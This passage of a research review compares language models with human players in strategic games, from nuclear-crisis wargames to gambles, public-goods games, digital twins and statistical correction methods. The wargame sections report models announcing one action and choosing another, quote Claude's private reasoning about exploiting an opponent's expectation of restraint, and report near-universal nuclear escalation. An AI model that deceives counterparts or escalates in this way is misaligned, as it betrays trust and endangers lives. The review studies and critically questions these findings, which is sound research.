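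The models were worst at representing different kinds of people. When the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist, the simulated teams' choices didn't differ significantly from those of teams described as aggressive sociopaths. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models to make them argue.

### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

More recent studies use newer models but have no human players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne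 numbered them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini 50 percent. Claude's record depended on how extreme the action was:

| Level of Claude's action | Same as announced | Weaker than announced | Stronger than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
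| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust with small moves and then breaking it when the stakes rise. Some of Claude's private reasoning supports this interpretation. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account, quotes Claude as expecting its opponent to count on restraint and writing that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation."

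The table is weaker evidence of a strategy because it sorts turns by how strong the action was. Even if the gap between what a player announced and did were random, strong actions would tend to exceed the announcement and weak ones would tend to fall short of it.

Payne describes the announcements in one place as a way to communicate within a turn, but in the detailed procedure each player sees the other's announcement only on the next turn, along with the action. If the detailed procedure is right, a false announcement couldn't mislead the opponent about the current move and could only affect how far the opponent trusted later announcements.

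One of Payne's main examples of deception is less clear than it seems. GPT-5.2 had been restrained for most of a game with a deadline. On turn 18 it announced an action at level 350 but chose one at level 80. On turn 19 it announced 725 and chose 725. The simulation included random accidents that could make an action more extreme, and one of these raised the action to level 1,000, all-out nuclear war. The attack surprised Gemini, the opponent, because GPT-5.2 had been restrained earlier, not because its last announcement was false.

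The models also predicted one another's actions. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers these fairly accurate, but 85 points can be a large error at the lower end of the scale, where major conventional operations are at 80 and nuclear signaling starts at 125. It would help to know how well a simple rule would have done, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action.

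### How often the models used nuclear weapons

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, and at least one side threatened larger strategic strikes in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of accidents and once because Gemini chose it. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

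Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on GPT-5.2. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of its most extreme action per game rose from 175 to 900. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of each scenario.

Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models did. The decisions of real leaders since 1945 don't provide a comparison either, because those leaders faced different choices under different rules, with real lives at stake. The newsletter Import AI (2026) nonetheless reported that the models tended to use nuclear weapons "more often and earlier than humans in the same scenario."

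The rules of the simulation may have encouraged escalation. Each turn, the player who took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a player who gained enough territory won. Nuclear attacks damaged both sides' forces and risked accidents, but a player who made a concession would usually lose ground, so people who wanted to win might have escalated too.

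The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. Payne points out that each model kept its own style when playing either leader, and that the three models behaved very differently under the same rules. This is a good argument that the differences came from the models themselves, though each pair played only six games. It doesn't explain why all three escalated so much.

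### What makes models escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the cause is the models' training text. Writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts are less likely to reach the training data. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models but not about how people would behave in a crisis.

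In September 2026, League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, described a wargame that points to a different cause. It also had only AI players, and the article doesn't name the models. Two nuclear states, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute. The researchers tried three versions:

| Version | Red's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original crisis | Chosen by the player | Nuclear demonstrations, but no war |
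| Red also has new tactical nuclear weapons | Chosen by the player | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red has orders to settle the dispute on its own terms | Set by the researchers | Nuclear weapons used |

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. They ran each version only a few times, so they don't claim to have shown this. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. But players in the third version also had this freedom and still used nuclear weapons, so nuclear use doesn't require a menu of violent options.

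The two explanations are compatible. A model might have learned from its training text that a leader ordered to win a dispute should threaten and escalate, and it might behave quite differently without such orders. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with a single fixed model, varying only the goals and the way players choose moves. This would show which of the two matters more for that model. Running one model many times would measure its tendencies more precisely, including any that people don't share, but it would not show whether people behave the same way.

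They also found that a model can repeat history instead of responding to the game. In a separate set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

To test whether models escalate more than people, researchers would need people to play with the same roles, goals, options and deadlines as the models. Lamparth and colleagues came close, but their models are old and their game wasn't about nuclear war. Even experts are an imperfect standard because, as League and Dawson note, wargames encourage players to act more than they would in reality. A model that matched expert players might therefore still mispredict how leaders behave in a real crisis.

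## Why models and people play differently

Researchers disagree about whether escalation in wargames comes from a model's training text or from the game's goals. In much simpler games, models often guess lower numbers than people, cooperate more and repeat the same choice. Proposed causes of these differences include how models predict people will play, what they can recall from training text, how companies train them, and how much they reason before answering.

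### Expecting people to be rational

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on choices between gambles. For example, a person might choose between $5 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone who maximizes average winnings takes it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

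The researchers used existing data on people's choices in 9,831 problems and asked the models what a person would choose. The table shows correlations for three of the models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Predictions by | Correlation with the higher average payoff | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, answer only | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, step by step | 0.57 | 0.46 |
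| GPT-4 Turbo, answer only | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the option that had the higher average payoff. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that people would be far more rational than they were. When it was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

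Reasoning also raised every model's correlation with people, but the more rational predictions could still have larger errors, partly because they were all-or-nothing. If 60 percent of people take a gamble, a forecast of 100 percent is off by 40 points, while a forecast of 50 percent is off by only 10. With reasoning, the average squared error of Llama 3 8B rose from 0.13 to 0.20.

In a second task, models and people judged how much somebody liked a candy from what they gave up to get it. For example, choosing it over two other candies shows a stronger preference than choosing it over one. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so Liu and colleagues conclude that models match how people think about others better than how people act. They didn't ask people to predict the gambles, though, so it isn't known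 whether people would have predicted them better than the models did.

Overestimating people's rationality could explain models' low guesses in the beauty contest, since a player who expects rational opponents should guess close to 0. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses the same game to reach the conclusion in its title. The two findings are compatible, because a model could expect people to be less rational than itself and still overestimate how rational they are.

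But GPT-4o was almost as rational when it chose between the gambles itself, and its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the higher average payoff. That task had no opponent to misjudge. The model may work out the best choice and then predict that people will make it. Wrong expectations also can't explain why some models cooperate more than people in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

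### Textbook answers and human departures

Teo proposes that a person's choice is a classical baseline, such as the Nash equilibrium, plus a structured error:

human choice = baseline + error.

A model's choice in a famous game should be the baseline alone.

In an ultimatum game over $10, the baseline puts the lowest acceptable offer at about $0, but people often refuse less than about $3, so the baseline is off by about $3. A simple fairness rule produces this error. Suppose a responder subtracts $1.50 from the value of an offer for every dollar it falls short of an even split. She accepts an offer of $4, which is worth 4 − 1.5 = $2.50 to her, but refuses an offer of $2, which is worth 2 − 4.5 = −$2.50.

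Teo attributes the error to people's limited ability to calculate. On this account, models avoid it because their training text already contains the worked solution. But the ultimatum game is an awkward example of this error, because anyone can see that $2 is more than nothing. People who refuse the $2 probably care about fairness, which is a preference rather than a mistake.

Models also depart from the baseline. In one study in Teo's table, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which is further from the baseline of 0 percent than the 37 percent for people. Dagaev and colleagues found that many models playing Colonel Blotto stayed near an even split, which is easy to beat. In the ultimatum game, the responders that Aher and colleagues simulated usually refused $1, as people do.

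Teo explains cases like the last one by arguing that a prompt can lead a model to recall examples of human behavior instead of the textbook solution. This is consistent with Aher's prompts, which described named people. But if recall can produce either the baseline or the human choice, Teo needs to specify in advance which one to expect.

This explanation makes some testable predictions. One is that rewording a game should change a model's choices more than people's. GPT-4o mini's large shift in the beauty contest after a paraphrase fits this, although nobody gave people the paraphrased version. Another is that a model's moves shouldn't depend on earlier rounds as people's do, but in the rock-paper-scissors games of Zheng and colleagues, the last result often affected the models' next moves as well as people's.

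New games provide a stronger test because models have no solution to recall. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate 50 betting games with cards and calculated the equilibrium for 27 of them. For 24 of these, it measured how many chips each decision gave up compared with the best action, assuming equilibrium play afterwards. GPT-6 Astra, a model from fall 2026, gave up nothing in 99 percent of its decisions. It might have used general knowledge of poker, but the strongest models' lead over weaker ones was no smaller in games that were less like poker. The results show that the best models can reach equilibrium-quality play without having seen the solution, though the study had no human players to compare them with.

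### Training for helpfulness

Companies first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This second stage is called post-training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base versions of Llama 3.1 with versions that had different kinds of post-training.

When the researchers asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favored 7, while the base versions chose much more evenly. The researchers then had the models play against a program that had access to the probability of each move. If a model's probabilities were 0.6 for rock and 0.2 each for paper and scissors, the program played paper, so the model would lose 60 percent of the time and win 20 percent, for a net score of −40. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the most likely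 of seven hiding places.

| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Rock-paper-scissors, net score | Hide-and-seek, net score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −15 | +51 |
| Trained on example answers only | −21 | +6 |
| Meta's full post-training | −50 | −38 |
| Perfectly random player, for comparison | 0 | +71 |

This is good evidence that post-training makes models more predictable, but it doesn't show that it makes them less human. People also favor 7 when asked for a random number. In sequences of numbers, the post-trained models avoided repeating a number, as people do, while the base models repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance.

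In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. They measured the probability that base and post-trained versions of three model families assigned to each response. The base version predicted people better in almost every comparison. On average, instruction-tuned versions were worse by 0.11 standard deviations and reasoning versions by 0.14. These effects are small, but the gap for instruction-tuned models has grown with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models have kept improving.

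Greater predictability is only part of the reason. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy fell along with log-likelihood after post-training. If post-training had only raised the probability of each model's top choice, log-likelihood could have fallen, but accuracy would have stayed the same. Post-training must therefore also have changed which choices the models rated most likely.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. A score of 100 means a perfect match to a group's answers, and 0 means no better than treating every option as equally likely. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 and the base version 13.3, but the same base version was the best predictor in the study by Binz and colleagues.

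The two studies got predictions from models in different ways. Hu and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to write down what percentage of a group would choose each option, but read the base models' probabilities directly. Binz and colleagues measured the probability of each person's next response, given the record of the session so far. Jang and colleagues showed that a model can describe a distribution it can't sample from. Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided. The worsening matters more for games like 11–20, where people spread their choices over several options.

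Post-training may also explain some of the extra cooperation. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters in a game where players contribute to a shared pool. Instruction-tuned versions contributed more in the first round than base versions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply recall the textbook answer of contributing nothing.

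### Deciding to randomize

A model that should randomize can fail because it doesn't realize that it should or because it can't produce random choices. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated these two causes with a game in which two players each have seven horses of different speeds and race one unused horse per round. Choosing at random is an equilibrium. Before every move, Yang gave each model a randomly picked horse, which it could use or ignore.

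The weaker models mostly ignored the random pick, even when the prompt explained that random choice was the equilibrium. Stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, used it more after that explanation, especially against other strong models. The models often didn't use randomness even when it was available, so difficulty producing it is only part of the problem. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments, and the only human comparison was a small informal trial.

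Newer models still rarely randomize. Shadarevian and colleagues gave models the same prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium requires a mixture. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9 percent of these points, though GPT-5.4 came close to the right mixture. An opponent who knew exactly how GPT-6 Astra played at these points could have gained only about 0.02 chips per deal.

A model that fails to randomize can therefore still play these games well. It may also still resemble people, who are bad at randomizing too. To simulate people, a model's patterns must resemble theirs, and a model that gives the same answer every time can't reproduce a group whose members give different answers.

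### More reasoning

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models and 360 Americans on gambles. The frontier reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much like someone who maximizes average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The correlations for ordinary chat models were below 0.5, and the correlation for people was 0.14. No frontier model closely resembled people. The highest correlation with people's choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models matched people considerably less closely than the chat models did.

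Comparing versions of the same open model suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. A mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B was much closer to the payoff maximizer than the ordinary version was, and somewhat less like people. Olmo 3 7B was an exception, since its reasoning version was slightly more like people. The study probably exaggerates how much reasoning models generally differ from people, because it used only three basic pairs of gambles, similar to well-known ones in which people don't maximize average payoff.

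Also, when Ge and colleagues replaced stated odds with a list of past payouts, all the frontier models made choices closer to people's. One likely reason is that the best option is easier to calculate when the odds are given.

Reasoning models sometimes cooperate more than models without reasoning. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a harmony game, in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. Reasoning models cooperated in every round, while models without reasoning often didn't. GPT-5.2 cooperated in every round even when the researchers set its reasoning effort to the minimum. Reasoning seems to move models toward the equilibrium, which may be more or less cooperative than how people play.

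Other results limit how far this explanation goes:

- Hu and colleagues found that extra reasoning made little difference to how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted groups. It scored 40.8 without extended reasoning and 39.5 with it.
- Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models became more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.
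- Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found that describing a purchase as a treat made all 12 of their models more likely to choose the expensive product. Reasoning didn't reliably reduce such effects and sometimes increased them.

These results suggest that reasoning makes models less like people mainly when the models can calculate a best answer that people don't choose. When there is no such answer, as with many preferences, more capable models can behave more like people.

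### One model in place of many people

Human groups contain different kinds of players, but most simulations run one model many times. *Rationality Check!* (2025) found that groups of models were more cooperative and more alike than human groups. Researchers can raise a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, but Teo found that this mostly spreads choices around a single typical answer. On one measure, a single version of Qwen had a spread of 0.109, compared with 0.200 for people. Pooling different versions and settings raised the spread to 0.179.

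A lack of variety in the models' play can change how a whole game develops. In the shared-pool game, four players receive 20 tokens each in each of ten rounds, and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each player. People's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly at every model size. Teo concludes that models choose a level of reasoning at the start and don't revise their beliefs as the game goes on.

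A lack of variety among players could produce much the same result. Suppose four players each begin by giving 12 tokens and then match the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. They will contribute 12 forever. If one of them always gives nothing instead, the other three see an average of 8 and give 8, then 5.3, then 3.6, so contributions collapse without anyone changing their rule. The largest Qwen model responded to others much as cooperative people do, adding about half a token or more for each extra token the others gave. In a group of such players with no free riders, contributions might never decline.

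Variety can't explain another of Teo's results. Even when the prompt announced the last round, the largest model kept contributing about as much as before at four of the five temperatures, while people usually cut back. Stronger models may differ, since Teo cites a benchmark in which they defected at the end.

Mixing models doesn't necessarily reproduce a human population. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), some models avoided risk more than people did and others sought it more. A pool of them could match the human average even if no single model behaved like a typical person. Sun and colleagues tested pooling directly. According to the theory they used, describing a purchase as a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. Pooled models showed this pattern clearly for only one of five kinds of description.

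Models can also vary their moves and still reach the same result. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five copies of a model negotiated a regulation over 15 turns, and an authority decided anything left unresolved. With reasoning switched on, none of 135 negotiations ended in agreement. In one scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 took a different path every time and softened its position in 93 percent of runs, yet never reached a deal. When two of the model families kept structured notes, 84 of 90 negotiations ended in agreement, so both setups produced nearly uniform outcomes. The study had no human negotiators, but real negotiations over regulations reach full consensus about a third of the time.

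### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most of these explanations are compatible. Post-training can make a model both more cooperative and less varied. Reasoning can lead it to calculate the best choice, and it may then predict that people will choose the same way. The main conflict is between recall and calculation. Models that only recall solutions should move away from the equilibrium in new games, while models that calculate should stay close to it. The *GENSTRAT* results suggest that the strongest models of 2026 calculate, but smaller models may still depend on recall.

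One experiment could test all the explanations at once. It would use an open model available in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. People and models would play the 11–20 game and a newly invented game of similar difficulty, and half of each group would first see how earlier people had chosen. Each explanation predicts that a different change will bring the model's choices closer to people's:

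| Explanation | Change that should reduce the gap |
|---|---|
| Models expect too much rationality | Showing both groups how earlier people chose |
| Models recall textbook solutions | Replacing the famous game with the new one |
| Post-training changes choices | Using the base version instead of the instruction-tuned one |
| Reasoning leads to the equilibrium | Switching reasoning off, in both games |
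| One model can't represent a population | Pooling different versions, which should widen the spread |

Several of these changes could help, and the design would show how much each contributes. The researchers would need to sample choices from every version in the same way, one answer at a time. Otherwise they could mistake an effect of the sampling method for a difference between the models, as may have happened in the comparisons of base and instruction-tuned versions.

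## Using models in place of human subjects

Given these gaps between models and people, some researchers would let a model replace human subjects only after it has passed suitable tests. Others would use models only to plan experiments, and others would keep them out of research on strategic behavior.

Researchers often need to predict how people will play a game that nobody has played, and one argument for using a language model is that the alternatives are poor. Human data from an older game may not carry over, equilibrium theory often predicts people badly, and a statistical program trained on one game usually can't handle new rules. Benjamin Manning and John Horton argue in *General Social Agents* that a language model can attempt any game that researchers can describe in words. To find out how far to trust it, they have people play a random sample of the games they care about. The model's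 average accuracy in that sample is then a fair estimate of its average accuracy in the rest.

A more cautious view is that simulations should only help researchers choose which experiments to run. Horton recommended this in earlier work, and Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, suggest using their model to screen hypotheses. A researcher with fifty ideas and money for five experiments could simulate all fifty and test the five most promising on people. Those experiments will expose any idea the simulation wrongly favored, but an idea it wrongly ruled out may never be tested.

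Gao and colleagues make the strongest case against using models, though they call for caution rather than a ban. They argue that a model's success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another, even a similar one, and that researchers can keep changing prompts and models until they get the result they want. Fine-tuning requires plenty of human data, but simulation is most attractive when such data is scarce. They worry even about using simulations in pilot studies, because misleading results can give researchers false ideas that affect their later work. They also expect cheap simulated data to weaken the incentive to study real people, especially vulnerable and underrepresented groups.

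Part of this disagreement is about facts. If success in one game really told us nothing about the next, validation would be pointless.

### Agents tested on new games

Manning and Horton tested this with GPT-4o, starting with the 11–20 game. Without special instructions, the model chose 19 in 87 percent of runs. They wrote ten instructions, most of which described how far ahead to reason, such as "You vary between a 1 and 2-level thinker." They looked for the mixture of instructions that produced choices closest to those of the 108 students in the original experiment. In the best mixture, 47 percent of the simulated players reasoned one to three steps ahead, 34 percent varied between zero and five steps, and 11 percent picked low numbers at random.

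They fitted this mixture only to the basic game and then tested it on the two variants. The table shows the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and otherwise measures how much average log-likelihood a forecaster loses by using the simulated distribution instead of the human one.

| Game | GPT-4o without instructions | Mixture of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game, used for fitting | 2.7 | 0.3 |
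| Asking for 20 can also earn the bonus | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Requests below 20 pay a flat 17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |

Another mixture, made of instructions such as "always pick 17", matched human choices in the basic game perfectly. But it did worse than GPT-4o without instructions in both variants, because the simulated players couldn't react to the new rules.

The next test used four new games, in which 955 people chose numbers from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7. The reasoning instructions reduced the divergence between the model's choices and people's by 53 to 73 percent compared with plain GPT-4o. In two of the games, GPT-4o with these instructions predicted people's choices better than the original students' choices did.

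Finally, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying features such as the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for earning it. They drew 1,500 at random and analyzed the choices of 4,249 people, about three per game. That was enough because they wanted to measure accuracy across the family, not in any single game. They collected the simulated players' choices before the people's and preregistered the main comparisons, a useful safeguard given their financial interest in simulation software.

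The instructed version of GPT-4o typically gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model did. The cognitive hierarchy is a behavioral model similar to level-k, and its players expect a mixture of less sophisticated opponents. For the equilibrium and both versions of GPT-4o, the researchers assumed players choose at random 20 percent of the time, so that no choice had a probability of zero.

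The instructed version beat random guessing by a factor of only 1.22. This is smaller than its gains over plain GPT-4o, the equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy, so all three did worse than random guessing. Manning and Horton have shown that validation in one game can carry over to many related ones, contrary to the strongest version of Gao's objection. But the forecasts are too rough to replace people in a study that depends on the exact distribution of choices in one game. They also cover only single choices of a number, not bargaining or lying.

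### Fine-tuning on past experiments

Kolluri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on people's answers instead of giving it written instructions. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 social-science experiments. They measured how closely the model's answers matched the distributions of human answers before and after training.

In experiments it had not trained on, the fine-tuned model matched people 26 percent better than the original model and 13 percent better than GPT-4o. When it had trained on some conditions of an experiment and predicted the others, the improvement over the original was 71 percent.

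Researchers can get the larger gain only if they have already run part of the experiment with people. For a completely new experiment, the improvement is 26 percent, which can still leave a poor match if the model started with one. The results also cover social-science experiments in general, so they don't show how much this training helps in games. Similar training did not make Centaur match people in the 11–20 game.

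### Explaining the task to the model

In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) tried to improve simulations without any training. Their main example is a queueing experiment in which four people decide in turn whether to buy a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. Each has $4 and pays $1 per period of waiting. The wait is one period, plus one more for each earlier buyer.

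In one condition, nobody knows what the product is worth, and in the second, each person has a 50 percent chance of knowing. In the second condition, a queue suggests that the product is good, because an informed person may have chosen to buy it, while an empty queue suggests the opposite. When others might be informed, uninformed people in the human experiment bought less often at an empty queue and were less deterred by longer waits.

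GPT-4o missed this when given only the original instructions and a request to reason step by step. It used the product's average value of $1.75 and bought only if waiting cost less than that. So it bought after a one-period wait, which cost $1, but never after a wait of two or more periods.

Kong and colleagues then described both conditions to GPT-4o. It bought less at an empty queue when others might be informed, as people did, but it still never joined a queue. It reproduced both human findings only after they also told it to start with a belief about what it couldn't observe, consider what the visible cue suggested, and update the belief. Adding both the description and these instructions also worked in a crowdfunding game and with other models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. In a simpler task about consumer demand, the description alone was enough.

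The last instruction in the prompt gives away much of the answer, because it directs the model to look for signs of quality, and the experiment was meant to find out whether people treat a queue as one. A researcher who didn't already know how people behaved couldn't tell whether to include that instruction. The method is more useful for checking why a simulation failed, since it can show whether the model misunderstood the task or reasoned about it differently from people.

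### Decision models

A different approach is to use a decision model, which reads a situation and a list of options and immediately gives a probability for each option, without writing any text. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, November 2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and other families.

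The human data came from a survey about household spending, five economic games with seven roles in total, and a field experiment in which job applicants chose between a standard job and one with more or less flexibility, at different wages. The table compares the language models with the four decision models that scored highest on a general benchmark: Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and Perplexity.

| Human data | Closer to the whole distribution | Better at giving common human answers |
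|---|---|---|
| Spending survey | Decision models, in all 36 comparisons | No consistent difference |
| Economic games | Decision models, in 79 of 80 comparisons | Language models |
| Choice between jobs | Decision models | Not reported |

The difference was clearest in the job experiment. As the wage gap between the two jobs changed, people shifted gradually from one to the other, and the probabilities from the decision models also changed gradually. The language models tended to switch abruptly because they nearly always chose the job they rated higher.

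The result for games is harder to interpret. People's choices were so spread out that treating all ten ranges of numbers as equally likely was a strong baseline. A system can therefore get closer to the human distribution just by being less certain. Among the decision models, only some of the leading ones did significantly better than this baseline.

How the researchers questioned the models may also explain part of the gap. The decision models gave probabilities, while the language models gave one answer at a time, which is the method that failed in the tests by Jang and colleagues. Asking the language models for percentages would show how much of the advantage comes from the decision models themselves.

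Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that all three sets of human data were public before the systems were trained. They also removed an estimate of careless answers before comparing the job choices. About 25 to 30 percent of the applicants seemed to choose at random, while nearly all the systems did so less than 10 percent of the time. A simulation of real applicants would have to add this carelessness back.

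Decision models are still attractive for large simulations because they cost less to run. Saxena and colleagues estimate that simulating 10,000 people making choices over 50 periods would cost $3 to $9 with the cheapest leading decision model and $400 to $600 with the more expensive language models. But each game in this comparison involved only a single decision, so it is unknown whether decision models would respond to an opponent's earlier moves as people do.

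### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that has detailed information about a real person and answers in that person's place. If twins worked well, they would supply the variety that a single model lacks. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, according to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the paper's *Science Advances* version.

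The researchers gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other traits. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared the people's answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. Accuracy in the table is one minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. For example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 0.83.

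| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were about 75 percent accurate, but the same model reached 73 percent with no information about the person. Using hundreds of a person's answers made the predictions barely more accurate than using 14 demographic facts. The answers did raise the correlation, which measures how well the predictions distinguish people who give higher answers from those who give lower ones, but it remained low.

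An earlier study of digital twins based on interviews reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. A twin can score well across questions by agreeing with the statements that nearly everybody agrees with. Only correlations across people test whether the twins capture how individuals differ.

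The twins were not much better at predicting group averages. Their averages differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that asking roughly ten people would give a similarly accurate estimate. The twins also varied less than people and were often too rational. InternetUA reports that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.

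Models similarly lose individuality when they simulate respondents to public opinion surveys. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. A model given more facts about a person may therefore still behave like a stereotype of similar people rather than like that person.

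### Correcting model answers with a human sample

Inaccurate predictions can still be useful if researchers measure the errors. This approach is called prediction-powered inference. Broska, Howes and van Loon applied it to studies that combine people and models, a design they call "mixed subjects".

Suppose 100 people play a game and 50 of them cooperate. The researchers also have background information on 10,000 other people from the same population, and a model predicts whether each person in both groups would cooperate. It predicts that 70 percent of the 10,000 would cooperate. For the 100 who played, it predicts 68 percent, which is 18 percentage points too high. Subtracting this error from 70 gives a corrected estimate of 52 percent.

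The human sample removes the model's average error. The large group of predictions helps correct the estimate if those 100 people happen to be unusual. Here the model predicts slightly less cooperation for them than for the wider population, so the estimate moves up from 50 to 52. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) emphasizes that this method never treats predictions as real answers.

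How much it helps depends on the correlation r between the predictions and people's answers. The corrected estimate can be written as

average human answer + w × (average prediction for everybody else − average prediction for the people who played),

where w is a weight, which was 1 in the example. With n people and unlimited predictions, the variance of this estimate is

(s² − 2wrst + w²t²) / n,

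where s is the standard deviation of people's answers and t is that of the predictions. The best weight is w = rs/t, which reduces the variance to s²(1 − r²)/n. Since m people without a model would give a variance of s²/m, the combined study is worth

m = n / (1 − r²)

people. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule in another form: a model that explains half the variation in people's answers roughly halves the number of people needed. For 100 people, the formula gives:

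| Correlation between predictions and answers | What 100 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 people |
| 0.5 | 133 people |
| 0.7 | 196 people |
| 0.9 | 526 people |

So if the correlation is 0.5, even unlimited model answers improve the estimate only as much as 33 extra people would. At the digital twins' average correlation of about 0.2, the gain equals four extra people. If predictions vary as much as people's answers do and the researchers leave the weight w at 1, a correlation of 0.5 brings no gain, and a lower one makes the estimate worse than using the 100 people alone.

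The correlation must also hold across people, so the lack of variety in models' predictions is most harmful here. A model that predicts 19 for every player in the 11–20 game adds nothing, since its predictions can't show how the sample differs from the population.

The method also requires that the players be a random sample of the population, or that the researchers know how likely each person was to be included. Hullman and colleagues note that the model must not have trained on the players' answers. The formula becomes unreliable with fewer than about 20 people. It also assumes that answers are independent, which is often false in games because players in the same group react to one another. Ten groups of ten players may therefore provide much less information than 100 independent people.

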